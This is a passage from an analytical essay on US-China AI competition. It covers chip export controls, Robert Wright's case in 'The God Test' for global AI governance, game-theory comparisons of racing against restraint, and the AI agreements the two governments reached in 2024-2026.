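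Defenders of the controls reply that China would be building its own chips anyway. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council and later joined Anthropic, argued this in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. In industry after industry, Chhabra said, China has learned to make a product, pushed out the American competitor, and then used subsidies to go after the world market. He saw almost no chance of stopping China from doing the same in chips. He thought the race would be much tighter now if China had the chips as well as the talent and energy.

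On this view, the controls don't stop China from becoming self-sufficient, but they delay it, and a delay of several years is valuable if AI becomes powerful during those years.

History supports Chhabra on China's ambitions. In 2015, seven years before the controls of October 2022, Beijing launched Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that called for Chinese companies to make 40% of the chips used in China by 2020 and 70% by 2025. But they made only 5.9% in 2020, according to official American figures that Defense Priorities cites, and much of the money spent on the effort went to waste or fraud. Wright could fairly reply that the ambition had produced little until American pressure made it urgent.

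Much depends on which controls we mean. A ban on selling chips creates demand for Chinese ones, as Wright says, but a ban on selling chipmaking machines makes it harder for Chinese factories to meet that demand. Miller thinks that with free access to the machines, SMIC would probably have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, close behind TSMC. Instead, he wrote in mid-2025, China remained a marginal producer. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. In 2024 China had legally imported about 1 million of Nvidia's downgraded chips. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 were three times Huawei's expected output for 2025.

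Chris McGuire, another former official on Biden's National Security Council, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that AI chips differ from the industries China has already mastered. The output figures make this plausible for the next few years but are less informative about the 2030s, when a larger Chinese industry might no longer need foreign machines.

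China can also retaliate. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. China responded in October with sweeping limits on exports of rare earth minerals, which manufacturers around the world need for magnets and electronics. Both governments suspended these measures after Trump and Xi met at the end of that month. McGuire maintains that the United States has the advantage if a trade war escalates, but this episode looks more like a draw. Wright discussed the conflict with Triolo in *The US-China Microchip-Minerals Showdown*.

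### What the delay has bought

Miller's overall verdict on the controls, in July 2025, was mixed. They had badly hurt China's chipmaking and kept Chinese companies from supplying data centres abroad. He found only one announced deal for Huawei's AI chips outside China, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government retracted it. But the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, which scored about as well as American ones on standard tests. They might have made it harder to offer those models to large numbers of users, but this was uncertain because as many as 80% of China's AI chips were reportedly idle, often in data centres that state-owned companies ran badly. Miller mentions that the controls may have caused some of this waste by persuading state-owned companies that buying AI chips was a political duty.

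AI Frontiers also considered whether the gap between models would widen over the next year or two, as American companies built much larger data centres. Anthropic supports the controls, but its May 2026 estimate of an American lead of at least several months makes only a modest case for them. The controls also can't explain the whole lead, since American companies started ahead and have spent far more.

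Whether a lead of several months is worth the risk depends, like the case for racing, on whether a few months could bring a decisive strategic advantage. If they could, the controls may be extremely valuable to the United States, but China has an equally strong reason to attack the factories before it is too late. If a few months matter little, the danger to Taiwan is smaller, but so is the benefit of the controls. A defender of the controls can't assume that the lead is decisive when counting the benefits and ignore that assumption when considering how China might react.

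Selling China chips but not the machines to make them would avoid much of what Wright objects to. China would regain a stake in Taiwan's factories, and Huawei would lose customers to Nvidia. But Chinese AI companies would get the computing power they most lack, which is why Amodei opposes such sales. Washington moved some way towards this policy with the H200 licences, and Beijing held back most of the chips. Chhabra can take that as a sign that China was always going to replace American suppliers, while Wright can take it as a sign that China learned from the earlier bans not to rely on them. Either way, lifting the controls now might not restore the deterrent that Wright says they weakened, because Beijing no longer wants to depend on those chips.

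## Could the United States and China govern AI together?

Wright wants the United States and China to agree on limits to AI instead of racing, and to get along well enough that each can trust the other to keep those limits. The two governments have made a few agreements about AI since 2024, but none limits what either country can build.

### Why Wright wants more than treaties

Some of AI's dangers cross borders whatever one country does. Wright gives two examples in his *Scaling Laws* interview with Rozenshtein (2026). AI could help terrorists make a virus far worse than the one that caused COVID-19, and a strict American law wouldn't protect Americans if the terrorists used a model from another country. Someone could also release hacking software that copies itself from one data centre to the next, taking over computing power and growing stronger. Wright concludes that to feel safe, each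 country will need to know that nobody abroad is developing certain kinds of AI.

Wright thinks AI is harder to check than nuclear arms. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same chips can run a chatbot one day and train a dangerous model the next. Labenz told him on The Cognitive Revolution about proposals for chips that would report to a central authority whether they were training a model or running one. These chips still need serious engineering, and Labenz said that hopes of government support faded when Trump won the 2024 election.

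Wright wants both formal checks and what he calls organic transparency, meaning what countries learn about each other through ordinary trade, travel and contact. When Chinese and American businesspeople, scientists and performers have drinks together, he says, each country learns more about the other. His example is the Cold War, when Americans were fairly sure that neither Britain nor France was secretly planning anything against them, partly because so many people and companies went back and forth.

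But Britain and France were also allies against the Soviet Union, so Americans had little reason to suspect them. Friendly countries can hide weapons programmes too. In the early 1960s Israel assured Washington that its reactor at Dimona was for peaceful purposes, and then almost certainly used it to make nuclear weapons. An American who had drinks with a Chinese executive might learn that a company was building a huge data centre, which satellites would show anyway, but probably not what it was training there.

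Contact also creates opportunities for spies. Wright told Labenz that about 30 years ago China ordered a plane from Boeing for its leader, and it reportedly arrived with American listening devices, even in the bedroom. He isn't certain the story is true. His point was that everyone in China has heard it and Americans haven't, so Americans underestimate how threatening their country looks. But the story also illustrates how trade can make two countries trust each other less. Aschenbrenner wants to lock down the AI laboratories because he fears Chinese theft, but organic transparency would be most useful in those laboratories.

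There is some evidence that contact between the two countries can survive poor political relations. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus prize essay, argues that joint research on AI governance intensified during Trump's second term while cooperation on policy broke down. This is encouraging, although governance researchers are unlikely to know about a secret project.

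When Labenz asked Wright what he would do as president, Wright said he would start by getting the United States "out of the business of trying to govern other countries". He would deal with governments as they are, in the spirit of the UN Charter, and work with them on shared problems. He thinks sanctions over human rights basically never work, and says that in Cuba they have impoverished the people they were meant to help. "Never" is too strong, since sanctions probably helped end apartheid in South Africa, but Wright only needs the weaker claim that they won't change a country as powerful as China. He would also trade with China, stop making pointless threats against it, and keep talking to it about AI until each country saw the other as a competitor rather than an adversary.

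### Governance without a world government

Rozenshtein thought *The God Test* ultimately called for a kind of world government. Wright prefers the phrase "global governance", partly because it provokes less hostility and partly because "world government" suggests more centralisation. He concedes that concentrated power is always dangerous and that AI makes it more so. He worries about giving the US president too much control over AI, but he worries even more about concentrated power at the global level, because if a world government became totalitarian, no rival country would be left to oppose it.

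Aschenbrenner also fears a dictatorship that nobody could remove, but he thinks that losing the race would lead to it. Wright's answer is to have only as much global governance as the technology requires, keep it as decentralised as possible, and give every country a say. The United States and China could do a lot by themselves, and he would prefer that neither dominate AI. He expects some kind of global order to emerge anyway. In the book he describes the choice as "build yourself a home or stumble your way into a prison", meaning that humanity can create this order carefully or throw it together in a crisis.

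Wright hasn't shown how a decentralised system would catch a determined cheat. An agency that could find and stop a secret superintelligence project would need the right to enter data centres in any country, and probably the power to punish governments that refused. A weaker agency would be less dangerous, but it would depend more on governments' goodwill. Wright spends more of the book on the psychology behind that goodwill than on policy.

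Wright thinks that natural selection left people with biases that make their own side look right. For example, we notice the political pressures on an ally's leaders when they do something bad, but tend to ignore those pressures when an enemy's leaders do the same thing. His remedy is cognitive empathy, which means working out how things look to someone else. He applied this idea to a remark by Nicholas Burns, a former American ambassador to China. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Burns said Trump should have objected to China's bullying of its neighbours, such as the Philippines. Wright agreed that China had been heavy-handed, but thought its leaders would have laughed at such a complaint from a country that had just attacked Venezuela and Iran. His point was that an American diplomat should have been able to predict that reaction, not that China was right.

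*The God Test* recommends mindfulness meditation as one way to weaken these biases. According to *Book review*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, Wright thinks teaching people to spot fallacies isn't enough, because they already spot them easily when they want to, and tribal loyalty affects whether they want to. The reviewer has meditated for about 20 years and become better at moderating tribal motives, but still found the advice "underwhelming" and wanted some detail about AI policy. Jacobin's *The Soul of AI and the Future of Humankind* praises the book's faith in humanity but calls for more scepticism and democratic control.

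Even if meditation works, it is slow, and few national leaders are likely to take it up in the next two or three years. Fear might work faster. Wright told Labenz that AI, unlike most technological dangers, might feel like the threats that people evolved to unite against, such as an approaching enemy tribe, because it is a form of intelligence. A review in The New Republic sympathised with global governance but doubted that AI would bring humanity together, since 80 years under the threat of nuclear war had "made us neither wiser nor more cooperative". This goes too far, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties that got rid of thousands of nuclear weapons. But they came close to war over Cuba first, and Wright told Lichtenberg he hopes cooperation won't take a catastrophe this time.

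### Would an agreement hold?

Rozenshtein's point that hawks would welcome cooperation if they could get it also applies to early Cold War strategists, who would have been happy to scrap nuclear weapons together with a friendly Soviet Union. He thinks the important question is whether institutions can make cooperation hold when each side worries that the other will take advantage of it. Wright answered with his general principles for global governance and then returned to psychology, without describing an institution that could do this.

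Whether goodwill could be enough depends on what each country would gain by cheating. Suppose each can either hold back on AI or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the United States in two games. China's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

| United States | China | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 |
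| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the value of racing alone, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although they could have had 3. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while each can catch a hare alone. In this game, the United States does best to hold back if China does and to race if China races. If q is the probability that China will hold back, then holding back is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above one half.

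Wright's argument fits the stag hunt. If he is right, trust is extremely valuable, and organic transparency and cognitive empathy could help by raising q. Aschenbrenner's argument fits the prisoner's dilemma, because he thinks a lead of a few months could bring dominance. Trust doesn't help in that game, because a country gains by racing even if it is certain its rival will hold back.

Inspections could turn the prisoner's dilemma into the other game. Suppose a country that cheats has a probability d of being caught early enough for its rival to catch up, and gets only 1 if that happens. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + d, or 4 − 3d, on average. If d is above one third, that is less than the 3 each country gets when both cooperate, which is a reason to take Amodei's idea of a verifiable freeze seriously. But if a lead of a few months is decisive, inspectors would have to find a secret project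 almost immediately.

If a country that races alone is likely to lose control of its AI, winning is worth much less than 4, even if nobody is checking. Wright told Labenz that he doesn't understand people who call themselves AI safety hawks and still want "a breakneck international race". They answer, as Aschenbrenner does, that only a long lead makes it safe to slow down.

Finite Ape's blog review *The God Test* (2026) argues that a country that secretly keeps improving its AI gains even if there is never a conflict. Wright's book describes how Kennedy and Khrushchev used cognitive empathy to resolve the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The reviewer replies that nuclear weapons do little for their owners in peacetime, so two countries may be just as well off if neither has them, whereas AI does useful work every day and its owner can keep the profits. The reviewer, who has followed Wright for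 about 15 years, also complains that Wright never considers in the book whether any of what he wants could happen.

The point about profits is a strong objection to stopping AI progress altogether, but a weaker one to limiting the most dangerous systems. Nuclear reactors are profitable in peacetime too, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries run them under inspection. But useful AI is harder to separate from dangerous AI. Labenz thinks a narrow system, such as one that predicts how a drug will affect a patient, could be very capable without being likely to seek power. A terrorist could still misuse it, and Wright worries that a race to cure diseases might also make it easier to build biological weapons.

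Wright told Labenz that his opponents could fairly say that his own plan, like theirs, would be hard to pull off. "And if we fail, we fail," he said of working with China. Racing isn't safe just because cooperation is difficult. But failure would be damaging if the United States slowed down first and China didn't. Talking is much less risky, because the United States can negotiate a joint slowdown without slowing down first.

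### Who would write the rules?

Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser now at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, is more worried about what global rules would contain. He and Wright discussed the case against global AI governance in *The US-China AI Race* (2026), an episode of Wright's podcast recorded that June. Fedasiuk had set out his concerns less than three weeks earlier in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), an article with Audrye Wong that doesn't mention Wright.

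Wong and Fedasiuk argue that China's AI rules protect the Communist Party as well as the public. One standard requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each body of training data and reject the whole body if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and negative" information, which in practice includes facts the party dislikes. If other countries copied such rules, American companies would have to build censored models for them or leave those markets to Chinese competitors. China is working hard to shape international standards. In 2025 it filed 505 proposals with two of the main standards bodies, many related to AI and the internet.

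However, Wong and Fedasiuk want the United States to help write the global rules for AI, together with countries such as Japan, India and Britain. They also acknowledge that Washington and Beijing both want to stop bioterrorists and cybercriminals from using AI, so their argument is compatible with a narrow agreement on the dangers that worry Wright most. It is harder to reconcile with his wish to give every country a say, because many developing countries use cheap Chinese models and might vote for Chinese rules.

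### What the two governments have done

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This showed that the two rivals could agree on something about AI despite tense relations. But the agreement included no inspections and required little sacrifice, since neither government had much reason to let AI control its nuclear weapons. It is therefore weak evidence of whether they would give up something they wanted.

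The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) concluded that Trump's May 2026 Beijing summit produced few major new deals and left strategic competition unchanged. Around that time, though, the two governments reopened talks on AI. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities, had alarmed American officials. Wright told Lichtenberg that the renewed dialogue gave him some hope. The talks also fit his idea that fear of AI can bring rivals together, although the two governments had only agreed to talk.

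Over the summer the two countries competed to lead global AI governance. On 16 July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai without the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two sides were moving further apart. But in early September both joined a G20 statement supporting policies that encourage innovation. Hawks like Fedasiuk can point to the Shanghai organisation as evidence that China will write the rules if America doesn't.

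Later that month Xi spent three days in Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that the governments would speed up work on military crisis communications. A hotline could prevent the kind of mistake that makes MAIM dangerous. If a training run failed mysteriously, for example, one government could call the other before assuming sabotage and retaliating. But a hotline wouldn't show either government what the other was building. Berkowitz (2026) also noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear which incidents would count.

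In October, The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of Trump and Xi's next meeting. When the two met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they disagreed about regulation. Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced one agreement between them, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

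This pledge covers much more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but its meaning is unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge will work.

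Bessent said the pledge had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten the chip controls, including on foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. A hawk could say this proves the United States can race and make agreements at the same time. Wright accepts that a tense relationship allows some deals, but thinks a few probably won't be enough as AI grows more powerful.

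Xi's call in Shenzhen for human control of AI is harder to interpret. If he fears losing control of the technology, China has its own reason to want restraint, as in the stag hunt. But the call doesn't commit his government to anything, and a country that is behind has an interest in persuading its rival to be cautious.
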